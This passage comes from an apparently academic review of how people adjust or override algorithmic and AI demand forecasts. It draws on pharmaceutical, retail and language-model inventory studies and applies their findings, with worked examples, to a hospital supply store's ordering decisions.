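A hospital usually has to hold extra stock to avoid shortages. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by İşli and Aydın of a system that adjusts a hospital's ordering thresholds to how variable demand is. The system cut the number of days with a stockout by 81.5% and the work of ordering by 71.6%, but raised the hospital's exposure to inventory by 118.9%. If costs change in proportion to these figures, and leaving aside the saved work, the system is worth having if stockouts used to cost at least 1.46 times as much as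 inventory (118.9 ÷ 81.5). That is likely for a drug that children need to keep breathing, but less likely for one with a short shelf life and a good substitute.

### Drug companies' sales forecasts

The best-known records of people changing forecasts for medical products come from Organon, a Dutch pharmaceutical company, and cover monthly sales from October 2004 to October 2006. Headquarters produced statistical forecasts from past sales and sent them to one or two experts in each of 37 countries, who could change them as they saw fit. These were forecasts of the company's sales, not of hospital use.

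Franses and Legerstee (2009), in *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts*, found that experts often changed the software's forecasts for individual product lines (stock-keeping units, or SKUs), usually upwards. The changes were largely predictable. An expert's earlier changes had about three times as much influence on the next one as the software's past errors did, which looks more like habit than a response to news.

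The experts' changes did not help on average. Franses and Legerstee's *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (2010) concludes that the experts' forecasts were at best as good as the software's and more often worse, because the experts gave their own contribution too much weight. Franses and Legerstee extended the analysis to forecasts up to a year ahead in *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (2010). The experts changed about 95% of the forecasts, however far ahead they were. For forecasts one month ahead, the experts' error was 2.3% larger than the software's in the median case and 20% larger on average, because a few of the experts' forecasts were very bad.

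Averaging the software's and the expert's forecasts worked better than using either one. If the software forecast 100 boxes and the expert 160, the company would have done better to enter 130. Averaging cut the median error by 6% to 8% compared with the software alone, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. So the experts knew something useful, but they moved too far from the software's figure. Their weight on advice can't be calculated because the records don't include the forecasts they would have made before seeing the software's. In a survey that Franses and Legerstee cite, about half of the experts said they ignored the software when making their own forecasts.

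Part of the experts' bonus depended on their forecasts six months ahead, so these records also show how people behaved when errors could cost them money. Franses and Legerstee conclude that the experts overweighted their own judgment most in the six-month forecasts, but the evidence for this is thin. The experts made larger changes to forecasts nine months ahead than to those six months ahead, and the median loss of accuracy was about 3% at both three and six months. The conclusion comes from a regression of actual sales on the software's forecast and the expert's contribution. A large coefficient on the expert's contribution could equally mean that the contribution was informative. Only the six-month forecasts carried a bonus, so the effect of the money can't be separated from other features of forecasts that far ahead.

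In *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016) used the same records to study what experts did after a bad change to a forecast. They scored each change by dividing it by the change that would have made the forecast perfect. If the software forecasts 100 boxes and the company sells 120, an expert who enters 110 scores 0.5, one who enters 150 scores 2.5, and one who enters 90 scores −0.5. A score between 0 and 2 means the change made the forecast more accurate. Only 49% of the roughly 18,000 changes did, and overall the experts' forecasts were 2.1% less accurate than the software's.

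A quarter of the changes were what Petropoulos and colleagues call big losses, with a score below −1 or above 3. Experts who had just made one were more likely to make another very large change and tended to repeat the mistake, often raising a forecast again after raising the previous month's far too high. After a big loss, their forecasts were 12% to 16% less accurate than the software's, whereas in other months they were 1.7% more accurate. But a big loss by this measure may cost the company little. If the software forecasts sales of 100 boxes, the expert changes this to 105 and the company sells 101, the score is 5, although the expert's forecast is only four boxes too high.

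The experts may also have had a reason to forecast too much. Petropoulos and colleagues note that a drug company suffers more from running out than from holding surplus stock, because drugs are fairly cheap to store. That could justify many modest increases, but it would not explain the occasional huge ones, or the 42% of changes that lowered the forecast. Without knowing the company's costs, nobody can say whether forecasts that were 2.1% less accurate lost it any money.

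*Accuracy and accuracy-implication metrics for intermittent demand* (Boylan and Syntetos, 2006) distinguishes measures of forecast error from measures of its effect on stock levels and service. Two later studies applied both kinds of measure to pharmaceutical data. *The effects of integrating management judgement into intermittent demand forecasts* (Syntetos, Nikolopoulos and colleagues, 2009) examined slow-moving products at the British branch of an international drug company, where forecasters changed the software's figures based on marketing intelligence. *Judging the judges through accuracy-implication metrics* (Syntetos, Nikolopoulos and Boylan, 2010) did the same for fast-moving products, measuring stock volume and the service level achieved. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the forecasters' changes in the 2010 study improved accuracy and significantly reduced inventory costs.

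Drug companies' experts did harm in one set of records and good in another, so a single figure for the value of human judgment in medical supply would be misleading. The software has also changed. Organon's used only past sales, so an expert who knew about a price change or a rival's product could easily have had an advantage over it, whereas many current systems also use prices and promotions.

Companies have replaced their forecasting software but kept overriding its forecasts. *Stability and innovation in the use of forecasting systems* (2020) follows a pharmaceutical company over 15 years. At the start, its managers believed that they were making extensive use of their forecasting system, but they were producing most of the forecasts by overriding it. For *Business forecasting methods*, Goodwin, Hoover and colleagues (2023) interviewed a forecaster at an American medical equipment company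 who had checked whether overrides there improved accuracy. Two-thirds of the overrides raised the forecast and generally made it worse, while the third that lowered it tended to reduce errors significantly. In the accompanying survey, barely half of the organisations checked whether their overrides improved their forecasts.

### Retail planners and AI forecasts

Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, analysed 30 million forecasts that an AI system made for a large European grocery chain in 2019. Each forecast covered one product in one shop on one day. Planners could change any forecast, but on average their changes did not improve accuracy. Large increases were common and often wrong, while large decreases were rarer and generally more accurate. The forecaster at the medical equipment company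 saw the same pattern.

*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary by KLU, the university where two of the researchers work, reports that the planners changed only about 5% of the forecasts. They intervened more often on expensive products. Half of their changes improved the forecast. Some changes failed because planners adjusted for weather and discounts that the system had already taken into account. For example, if the system raises an ice cream forecast from 100 to 140 because it expects a hot Saturday, a planner who has also seen the weather report and adds another 40 has counted the heat twice. When planners knew something the system could not, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance of an improvement could rise above 70%.

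The infusion store could have the same problem. A manager who hears that the hospital has scheduled more operations should raise the software's forecast only if the software does not already use the operating schedule. But the manager may be unable to find out which data the software uses, which would make it hard to tell what information the forecast already accounts for.

For *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. People lowered forecasts that had been running too high and raised those that had been running too low. They reacted more strongly to errors when the system was an AI, even when it performed exactly as well as a traditional model. As the system improved, they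 made smaller changes.

The researchers think that people expect more from AI and are more disappointed when it fails. That fits the early work on algorithm aversion better than it fits the flood and demand-forecasting experiments, in which people did not clearly punish algorithms more than humans for similar errors. But those experiments compared an algorithm with a person, while McKinley and colleagues compared two kinds of software. Their laboratory results are the better evidence on the effect of the AI label, because a retailer that installs an AI system changes the forecasts and the label together. The retailer's records are the better evidence that planners notice improvement. Hospital managers may therefore change a new system's figures heavily in the early weeks, when it performs poorly, and then gradually change them less. Whether those early changes would save or waste money depends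 on how good they are, which their size does not show.

The value people add to a forecast also seems to depend on how far ahead it is made. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment on about 1,888 products that a consumer-goods company supplied to one of China's largest online retailers. It compared forecasts made by the AI alone with forecasts in which people intervened at some or all of the steps. People helped most with long-range forecasts when uncertainty was low, and were least likely to help with short-range forecasts when uncertainty was high. In the Organon records, too, experts did least harm to forecasts 12 months ahead. On this evidence, a hospital manager is more likely to improve next year's purchasing plan for a steady product than next week's forecast in a chaotic month. Like the grocery study,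 this one measured only accuracy.

### An experiment that measured profit

In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report a field experiment at an automotive spare parts chain. An algorithm selected what to stock, using a demand forecast as one of its inputs. For some products but not others, the company's merchants could override the forecast before the algorithm used it. The overrides raised profit by 4.92% on average.

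The merchants changed the forecast and left the stocking decision to the algorithm. Schweitzer and Cachon had proposed this division of labour after their newsvendor experiments. The result is therefore evidence for letting people correct a forecast, but not for letting them overrule the order based on it.

The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, or about 700 products per merchant. When Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by the previous year's gross margin, the top tenth accounted for 66% of the total gain and the top fifth for 97%. The merchants' changes reduced profit on some low-margin products, which offset about a tenth of their gains on other products.

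The merchants did best with the 521 products whose sales were still growing. A new product gives an algorithm little history to learn from, and the average squared error on these products was 6.0 when the algorithm worked alone and 2.4 when merchants could intervene. On the 16,955 established products, overrides barely changed the average squared error, which was 2.26 without them and 2.25 with them. A company that looked only at this average, and not at the details in the table, might have stopped its merchants from overriding forecasts for established products, and it would have lost money by doing so.

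| Established products | Change in squared error with overrides | Change in profit with overrides, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| High-margin half | −0.55 | +0.118 |
| Low-margin half | +0.53 | −0.008 |

The merchants made forecasts more accurate for high-margin products and less accurate for low-margin ones. The two effects cancelled out in the average error but not in profit. Neither change in accuracy is statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them is, and so is the rise in profit on high-margin products. Kesavan and colleagues attribute the pattern to motivation, meaning that merchants cared more about the high-margin products. The merchants changed forecasts for those products slightly more often (82% of them, against 79%) and by more (17% on average, against 13%). This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody varied the merchants' motivation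 experimentally.

Kesavan and colleagues also work out how much a person has to know before an override helps. Let ε be the error in the software's forecast and η the change that the person makes. The variance of the final error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 · cov(ε, η)

where the covariance, cov(ε, η), is negative if the person tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise forecasts that are too low. Every change adds var(η), whether or not the person knows anything. Overrides reduce the variance only if

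cov(ε, η) < −½ · var(η)

Suppose the software's errors have a standard deviation of 10 infusion sets and the manager's changes have a standard deviation of 8. If the correlation between the changes and the errors is −0.3, the manager moves the forecast in the right direction more often than not. But the variance of the final forecast's errors is 100 + 64 − 48 = 116, slightly worse than the software's 100. The changes only improve accuracy if the correlation is stronger than −0.4. A manager can have real private information and still reduce accuracy by making changes that are too large, as the experts at Organon seem to have done.

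The merchants passed this test. Across all products, their changes added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770. The changes hardly altered the average bias, so the improvement came from knowing which forecasts were wrong rather than from correcting a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Established products were the only group in which profit rose while accuracy stayed the same.

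Comparing the 4.92% with the grocery chain's result does not show that merchants are better than planners. The grocery researchers did not measure profit, and the chain's planners might have done well by that standard too. The tasks also differed, since the grocery planners corrected forecasts for single days, while the merchants reviewed products for many shops at a time.

### When a worse forecast costs less

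An override can make forecasts less accurate and still save money for three reasons, which a hospital could face all at once.

The simplest reason a manager's change can save money while making a forecast less accurate is that shortages and surpluses cost different amounts. Suppose each missing infusion set costs €8 and each spare one costs €2. A manager who raises the software's figure of 100 to 117, the best order, cuts the average cost from €80 to €56 a week. The average miss rises from 16 sets to 21, so an analyst who scored the 117 as a forecast would call the change a failure.

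Products also differ in value, as they did in the spare-parts chain. Suppose a manager is responsible for gauze and catheters, and the wards use about 100 packs of gauze and 20 catheters a week. Each pack of gauze too many or too few costs €0.10, while each catheter too many or too few costs €50.

| Product | Average miss, software | Average miss, after overrides | Weekly cost, software | Weekly cost, after overrides |
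|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauze | 20 packs (20%) | 26 packs (26%) | €2.00 | €2.60 |
| Catheters | 4 (20%) | 3 (15%) | €200.00 | €150.00 |

The overrides save the store €49.40 a week, even though they raise the average percentage error from 20% to 20.5%. If the manager had instead cut the gauze error to 15% and let the catheter error grow to 26%, the average error would also have been 20.5%, but the store would have lost €59.50 a week.

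Private information can have the same effect, even when it is usually wrong. Suppose a nurse tells the manager that a flu outbreak may be starting, and there is a one-in-four chance that the wards will need 160 sets next week instead of the 100 that the software forecasts. Ordering 160 leaves 60 spare sets in three such weeks out of four, at an average cost of €90 a week. Ordering 100 leaves the wards 60 sets short in the fourth, at an average cost of €120 a week. Acting on the rumour therefore saves an average of €30 a week, even though it makes the forecast worse in most weeks and triples the average miss from 15 sets to 45. At these prices, acting on a rumour saves money on average if it has more than a 20% chance of being true.

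The manager will rarely know that chance exactly. Rekik and colleagues (2017) model a newsvendor whose manager receives a signal that may be false, and find in simulations that adjusting the order can pay even when the manager does not know how likely the signal is to be correct. The store would still benefit from recording each override and its reason, which would show how often rumours of flu come true.

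The grocery and Organon researchers counted the overrides that helped, but such counts are little guide to the overrides' financial effect. A planner whose changes help half of the time may be making money, losing it or breaking even, depending on which changes help. These examples also don't show that inaccurate overrides usually make money. If the manager ordered 160 every week out of general anxiety, the average miss would be much the same as for a manager who acts on rumours, but the store would waste money. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs the cost of each error and the reason for each change.

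### Why shop results may not carry over to hospitals

A shop that runs out of a part loses the profit on it, so margin is a fair guide to which forecasts deserve attention. The spare-parts merchants created value by concentrating on the products that earned the most, and the grocery planners also intervened more on expensive products. In a hospital, an item's price can be a very poor guide. An infusion set may cost €2, but running out of it may delay urgent treatment. Hospital managers who focused on expensive items would study the forecasts for implants and neglect those for tubing. Their overrides might then reduce spending on supplies but leave more patients without the items they need. The hospital would have to rank items by the harm a shortage causes, using information that invoices don't contain.

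The cost of surplus stock depends on whether it will expire before it is used. Most spare parts can sit on a shelf for a long time, and 20 spare infusion sets will probably be used next week at almost no cost to the store. When a drug has three months left, the first surplus boxes also cost little because patients will need them soon, but each box beyond what the wards can use in that time is a total loss. The critical ratio assumes a constant cost per unit, which would be too high for the first surplus boxes and too low for those that expire. Fresh food resembles short-dated drugs in this respect. The grocery study found that freshness affected how planners made changes, but it did not measure how those changes affected the amount of food thrown away.

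A hospital shortage can cost more or less than a retail one, depending on whether substitutes are available. A shop loses little if a customer who can't find one brand of oil buys another there. Surgeons can also use substitutes for missing gauze, as the experiment in Utah and at Duke assumes, but a patient may have no alternative to a particular drug. Substitution also makes forecasts less accurate. If a supplier fails to deliver one size of catheter, the wards will use more of the next size, and software that learns from past use will forecast both sizes wrongly. A manager who has heard from the supplier knows about the problem days before it shows up in the usage data. Overrides may therefore be worth more in a hospital than in a shop when deliveries fail, although nobody has measured this.

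Rare surges are the hardest events to study from past records. The grocery data cover only 2019, so they end just before the pandemic. In the budesonide study, the 14 models' forecasts differed from actual use by an average of 93% in August 2025, compared with 9% in January. Someone at the hospital might have anticipated the change, or might have made the forecast worse. Revilla and colleagues found that people helped least with short-term forecasts under high uncertainty, conditions fairly typical of the first weeks of an epidemic. But a retailer's most uncertain products have little in common with an epidemic, which a hospital's own doctors may be the first to notice.

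A yearly review of overrides could easily mislead the hospital. Suppose a manager's cautious overrides cost the store €5 in each ordinary week and, once in five years, prevent a shortage that would have cost €4,000. Over the five years, the overrides cost €1,300 and save €4,000. But four of the five annual reviews will show only a €260 loss, and a hospital that acts on the first of these may forbid overrides before the year when they would have prevented the shortage.

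## Helping people follow good advice and override bad advice

A hospital that forbids overrides loses the manager's news about a flu outbreak, and one that accepts every change also pays for the manager's hunches. The store can keep more of the news and fewer of the hunches by following a procedure with five steps:

1. Find out whether the manager knows something relevant that the software does not use.
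2. Show the manager what information the software used.
3. Ask how much the software's forecast should change because of the manager's extra knowledge.
4. Limit changes that have no stated reason, and record every change.
5. Compare what the changed forecasts cost with what the software's would have cost.

Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, mostly with students and online workers.

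### The same weight every week

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people to predict demand for 20 products and gave them an algorithm's predictions. People tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm nearly the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information. This habit, which the researchers call *naïve advice-weighting*, raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

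Suppose the store's software forecasts 100 infusion sets in each of two weeks. In the first, an ordinary week, the manager forecasts 80 based on the same past use that the software analysed. In the second, surgeons add 20 unscheduled operations that need two sets each. The software has no record of these operations, but the manager hears about them and adds 40 to the usual 80, forecasting 120. The wards use 100 sets in the first week and 140 in the second. Each set too many or too few costs €5.

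| | Ordinary week | Week with extra surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Software's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own forecast | 80 | 120 |
| Halfway between them | 90 | 110 |
| Software's forecast plus private information | 100 | 140 |
| Cost of the halfway forecast | €50 | €150 |

A manager who always moves halfway toward the software's forecast relies on it too little in the ordinary week and too much in the surgery week. Choosing a different constant weight does not help, because every weight from 0 (ignoring the software) to 1 (copying it) costs €200 over the two weeks. Ignoring it costs €100 in each week, while copying it costs nothing in the ordinary week and €200 in the surgery week. Training that makes the manager generally more trusting or more sceptical would only move the loss from one week to the other.

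In the ordinary week, the benchmark weight on the software's forecast is 1, because the manager's estimate of 80 is based only on the same records and is less accurate.

The store can use its records to check whether a manager's forecasts contain extra information. It needs forecasts that the manager made before seeing the software's, from weeks when the software had similar data. Suppose the software forecast that the wards would use 100 sets in each of 20 such weeks. If the wards used an average of 112 sets when the manager had forecast more than 100, and 91 when the manager had forecast fewer, the manager probably knew something useful. If they used about 100 either way, the manager's forecasts added nothing. The store would need to repeat the check for different kinds of item, because a manager may hear a lot about surgery but very little about the children's ward.

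### Showing what the software used

Managers cannot tell whether they have information the software lacks unless they know what it already uses. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed people which inputs the algorithm used, and prediction error fell by 25%. This worked even when people could not see how the algorithm combined the inputs, so a hospital could do the same without understanding how its software works.

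The date of the information can be as important as its source. The label "Operating schedule" could lead the manager to assume that the software has counted the 20 extra operations. "Operating schedule as of Friday, 5 p.m." shows that a list added on Monday is missing.

Some software can also split its forecast into components. A display might divide the 100 sets into 80 for ordinary ward use, 5 for the time of year and 15 for planned operations. The manager could then see that the forecast includes surgery, but only operations already on the schedule. The evidence for such displays is indirect because it comes from showing people a list of inputs, rather than what each input contributes.

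Without this knowledge, a manager may count the same news twice. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person who may imperfectly combine private information with an AI's recommendation. One mistake they consider is *correlation neglect*, or treating overlapping evidence as independent. The grocery planners seem to have made this mistake when they raised forecasts because of hot weather that the system had already accounted for.

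Explaining how an algorithm works can have a different effect from listing its inputs. In *How Algorithm Complexity Drives the Effects on Use of Advice*, Haubitz and colleagues gave two groups the same algorithmic advice about spare parts and explained the algorithm's principles to one of them. The group that got the explanation followed the advice less often, although participants had said they would welcome such transparency. The algorithm was fairly simple, and people may have thought less of it once they understood it. A hospital whose software uses a plain moving average could see the same reaction. It would do better to list the inputs first, because they help the manager decide when to depart from the forecast.

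### Asking for an adjustment instead of a forecast

Most systems ask the manager for a final number. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose asking for the *private information adjustment*, which is how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information only the person has. The manager in the example would answer 0 in the ordinary week and 40 in the week with extra surgery. Adding these answers to the software's forecast gives 100 and 140, both correct. Even if the manager underestimated the effect of the extra surgery and answered 30, the two weeks would cost €50 in total instead of €200.

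Asking the manager only for an adjustment helps because it removes one source of random error. To make a complete forecast, the manager has to combine past use, the season and the operating schedule mentally, and may reach 80 one day and 95 the next from the same records. The software combines them the same way every time, so variation in how the manager reads the records no longer enters the forecast.

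Suppose news that only the manager has changes demand by an amount with a standard deviation σₙ. Let σᵤ be the standard deviation of the manager's random errors in reading the shared records, and σᵥ the standard deviation of their errors in judging the news. If the store has only the manager's complete forecast, it can see the gap between that forecast and the software's, but not how much of the gap is news. If the news and the errors are unrelated and normally distributed, the store should move towards the manager's forecast by this share of the gap:

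σₙ² / (σₙ² + σᵤ² + σᵥ²)

If the manager reports an adjustment instead, σᵤ² drops out. The table gives the results when σₙ is 20 sets, σᵤ is 20 and σᵥ is 10, assuming the software could forecast demand perfectly if it had the news.

| What the manager provides | Share the store should use | Remaining standard deviation | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 20.0 sets | €80 |
| A complete forecast | 0.44 of the gap | 14.9 sets | €59 |
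| An adjustment for private information | 0.80 of the adjustment | 8.9 sets | €36 |

A store that did not want to estimate these shares could add the whole adjustment, at a cost of €40 a week.

The benefit of asking for an adjustment instead of a complete forecast depends on where the manager's errors come from. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove that there is no benefit if the forecaster is perfectly consistent. The benefit grows with the forecaster's random error in using the shared data and shrinks with their random error in using private information. In the example, if the manager were much worse at judging the news (σᵥ = 30 sets), a complete forecast would cost €70 and an adjustment €66. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

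In a third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. Prediction error fell by 34%. This figure and the 25% for showing the inputs come from separate experiments, so the gap between them does not exactly measure the benefit of the new instruction.

The store's screen could show the question "How many sets should we add or subtract for something the software has not used?" The default answer should be zero, and the manager should name the event behind any other number. A manager who doesn't know the software's inputs may still report an adjustment for news that it already includes. A manager who fears shortages may also report 40 extra sets when the surgery list needs only 25, even if the store adds the safety margin separately.

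### Permission to make small changes

Some people reject an algorithm outright, so how well they would adjust its forecasts doesn't matter. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to estimate how 20 high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. A statistical model was available, and participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Most first had to decide whether to use the model for all 20 students or rely on their own estimates.

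Only 32% of participants chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share rose to 76% when they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could change any 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. Participants who could make changes were also more accurate and earned larger bonuses. In a later study, people were about as willing to use the model when they could make only severely restricted changes as when they had more freedom. Another study found that people who could make changes were more satisfied and did not lose confidence in the model after seeing it err. Limited changes also led to better long-term performance than unlimited ones.

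On average, people used only part of their freedom to adjust the forecasts. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7, and those who could change up to 10 forecasts changed 8.5. Only 39% of the second group used all 10 changes.

However, the model used the same nine facts about each student that the participants saw, so they had no private information. The experiment is good evidence that a little control makes people accept a model, but it cannot show whether they would make the right exceptions. With a limit of 10 sets, a store manager who prefers their own forecasts would enter 90 in the ordinary week and 110 in the week with extra surgery. The limit would cut the cost of the ordinary week from €100 to €50 but raise the cost of the other week from €100 to €150.

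Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that limiting the size of changes may be better than limiting their number, because participants who could change only some forecasts made larger changes. This makes sense when the changes are mostly noise. A hospital where managers occasionally receive important news may be better off limiting the number, which would still allow a correction of 40 sets. It could also allow small changes freely and require managers to name an event that justifies a larger one. This rule would need a trial, since managers might learn to invent events.

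### Accuracy figures, feedback and ranges

Telling people how accurate an algorithm is does not always fix underreliance. Everyone in the test-score experiment learned that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, and two-thirds still rejected it when they could not change its forecasts. An error of that size may sound large to people who do not know that their own will be larger. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people who checked facts with an AI's help responded too little to it, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information and less because they doubted the AI.

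A hospital should therefore show the manager's past errors next to the software's, for the same items and weeks. But when Tse and colleagues gave students practice and showed them their own errors, the students relied less on the poor algorithm and, as a side effect, also chose the good one less often.

Daschner and Obermaier found that feedback after every forecast makes people use more advice in general, including advice worse than their own forecasts. Daschner (2024), in *Essays on Trust, Behavior, and Decision-Making in the Human-Algorithm Interaction*, describes an earlier version of the study, in which 205 people forecast a new product's demand in nine countries with advice from either an algorithm or a colleague. Everyone received a fixed €2, and the five most accurate participants earned another €25 each. In half of the conditions, participants saw their own errors and the adviser's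 after each country.

The advice was usually better than the participants' forecasts, but in two countries it was worse. It missed by 14% in one and, because the researchers had altered it, by 50% in the other, while the typical participant missed by about 7% in both. People with feedback gave this bad advice 0.155 more weight than people without feedback, apparently because a run of good results had made them less critical of the next figure. People without feedback gave the bad advice less weight than the good advice that followed, perhaps because the bad figures looked implausible next to the sales chart.

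The value of feedback depends on how often the software fails. Suppose feedback raises a store manager's weight on the software from 0.40 to 0.55. If their errors are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 20 sets for the manager and 10 for the software, this saves about €8 in a normal week but costs about €35 in a week when the software misses by 50 sets. Over nine weeks, feedback saves the store about €32 if the software fails like this once, but loses about €12 if it fails twice, as the advice did in the experiment. Showing managers the results is therefore still worthwhile when the software seldom fails, even though it makes them rely more on bad advice.

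Participants gave the advice less weight after a bad forecast, but their reliance recovered after the next good one. Daschner suggests summarising performance over many forecasts, which might make people react less strongly to the latest result. A store could show the total cost of both forecasters' errors over the last 12 weeks and mark the weeks when the software failed. The experiment did not test such a summary.

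Showing a range around the forecast helped people rely less on bad advice. In a second experiment, 221 online participants made one forecast with good advice and then one with bad advice. Some saw a single number. Others saw a 70% range, which should contain the outcome 70% of the time, or the same range with its ends labelled "best case" and "worst case". People who saw the plain range gave the bad advice 0.21 less weight than those who saw a single number, and people who saw the labelled range gave it about 0.30 less. The weight people gave to good advice did not differ significantly.

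The typical person in a fourth group, which saw a 99% range, ignored both the good and the bad advice. The median weight on good advice was close to zero, compared with 0.58 for people who saw a single number. Yet the 99% range came from the same forecast with the same uncertainty. If the store's software forecasts 100 sets and its errors have a standard deviation of 10, the 70% range runs from 90 to 110 and the 99% range from 74 to 126. A manager who sees the wider range may conclude that the forecast is just a guess.

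Participants in this experiment received a fixed £1.50, so a bad forecast cost them nothing. They also made only two forecasts, always with the good advice first. A hospital that adopts ranges should also change the labels, because high demand is the best case for a company that sells infusion sets but not for a store that has to supply them. "Quiet week" and "busy week" would be clearer. The manager also can't learn from a range based on past use about a surgery list that the software has never received.

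### Adding a language model's reasons

A language model can use information that standard ordering software ignores, such as dates and product descriptions, and can explain its recommendation. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these abilities help people place better orders. In the study, 69 people played a classroom inventory game with three products, based on sales records from the clothing company H&M.

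A standard formula estimated demand from past sales, set a target stock and recommended an order. Each participant placed the orders for one product with only this recommendation. For another product, they also saw a language model's recommendation and written reasons before placing the orders. For the remaining product, the language model placed the orders, and the participant could give it written guidance every four periods. The researchers randomly assigned these arrangements to the products.

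The score is the player's profit as a share of what they would have earned by meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock.

| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model that saw the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Language model with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |
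| Person who saw both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |

People who saw advice from both the language model and the formula earned about 15% more than people who saw only the formula's advice. After allowing for differences between players and products, the estimated gain was 0.07 (95% interval about 0.03 to 0.10). People who saw both also did better than the language model alone, which is unusual because teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two working alone.

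The players helped most where the formula's assumptions failed. For one product, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on its way. Suppose a hospital store wants 150 infusion sets, has 30 and is waiting for 60 that the supplier has lost. Such a formula would recommend ordering 60 more when the store needs 120. The language model detected lost orders some of the time, and in the later periods players often ordered more than it recommended. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand and cut their orders for a blazer in summer.

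The average could rise even if no individual did better than both they and the language model could do separately, because weak players might have copied the model while strong ones ignored it. To test this, Baek and colleagues gave each player who had seen only the formula's advice the better of their own score and the language model's. They then compared these scores with those of players who had the language model's help. Suppose 80% of the first set of scores are 0.5 or lower, but only 20% of the second set are. At least 60% of people must then do better with help than both they and the model could do separately. By this method, the minimum share of people who gained was 60%, 30% and 36% for the three products. However, the average individual gain was clear for only one product, and the estimate for the blazer was slightly negative.

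The experiment added the language model's recommendation and its reasons together, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped or a second number alone would have been enough. The game was voluntary and did not affect grades, so people with a bonus or a job at stake might behave differently. Giving people only occasional influence produced a lower score than letting them make each decision, but the researchers note that stronger models or more frequent guidance could change this.

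A separate test without people compared the formula and the language model on 1,320 simulated inventory problems with different prices. As the critical ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.95, the share of periods in which the formula had stock left over rose from 47% to 60%, while the language model's share rose only from 74% to 76%. The language model tended to hold plenty of stock whether shortages cost little or a lot. The model tested was Gemini 3 Flash, an older Google model, and newer models may respond better to prices.

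For the store, the results favour using a language model to look for missing information, such as a late delivery or a change in the season, and a formula to turn the revised forecast into an order. This arrangement did best in the simulations when delivery times were fixed. When orders could disappear, it did worse than letting the language model place the order, because the formula still counted the lost stock. So the manager has to check the stock and delivery figures as well as the demand forecast.

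### Recording changes and pricing them

Each time a manager changes the software's forecast, the store should record both forecasts, the reason for the change and how many sets the wards needed. It can then calculate what each forecast would have cost. If the store runs out, the number of sets it issued will understate what the wards needed, so staff also have to record requests they could not meet. Otherwise, a manager who correctly raised a forecast may seem to have raised it too far.

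Sorting the changes by reason is more useful than adding them up. Suppose a manager makes 36 changes in a year. Six account for surgery lists missing from the software, and they reduce the cost of those weeks from €1,080 to €420. The manager makes the other 30 because the forecast "looks too low", and they raise the cost from €1,200 to €1,650. Together the changes save €210, so a review of the total alone would give the store no reason to change anything. The store would save another €450 by accepting the surgery changes and rejecting those based on hunches. It would be better still to send late surgery lists to the software automatically. The software would then have that information too, so the store would have to tell the manager to stop adjusting for it.

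The store should not ban a type of change after a single bad result, because six cases is a small sample and one year's results can be misleading when the events are rare.

A manager with 300 items to order cannot follow this procedure for all of them. In the fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues, the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones along with its prediction, though showing the prediction added almost no further benefit. A hospital could similarly let the software order items with steady demand, which would leave the manager more time for the rest. But the software can be confident about a week in which surgeons have just added 20 operations, because its confidence is based on data that may not include them. Staff therefore need a quick way to flag an item that the software would otherwise order automatically.

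The right remedy depends on which mistake people are making. Pressuring people to rely less on advice in general can do harm. For example, bonuses for independent work have reduced reliance on good answers more than on bad ones. The table lists common signs of each problem, along with a remedy and its main risk.

| Sign | Problem | Remedy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager accepts the software's figure despite news it does not include | Overreliance | Show the inputs and their dates, and ask for an adjustment | The manager exaggerates the adjustment to get more stock |
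| The manager accepts an implausible figure after a run of good forecasts | Overreliance | Show a 70% range around the forecast | A range that is too wide leads people to ignore good advice |
| The manager moves the same share of the way every week | Underreliance in ordinary weeks, overreliance when there is private information | Start the adjustment at zero and ask for a named event | The manager counts news that the software already includes |
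| The manager refuses to use accurate software | Underreliance | Allow small changes | The limit blocks a large correction that the wards need |
| The manager abandons the software after one bad week | Underreliance | Show both forecasters' error costs over many weeks | A good record makes the next bad forecast more persuasive |
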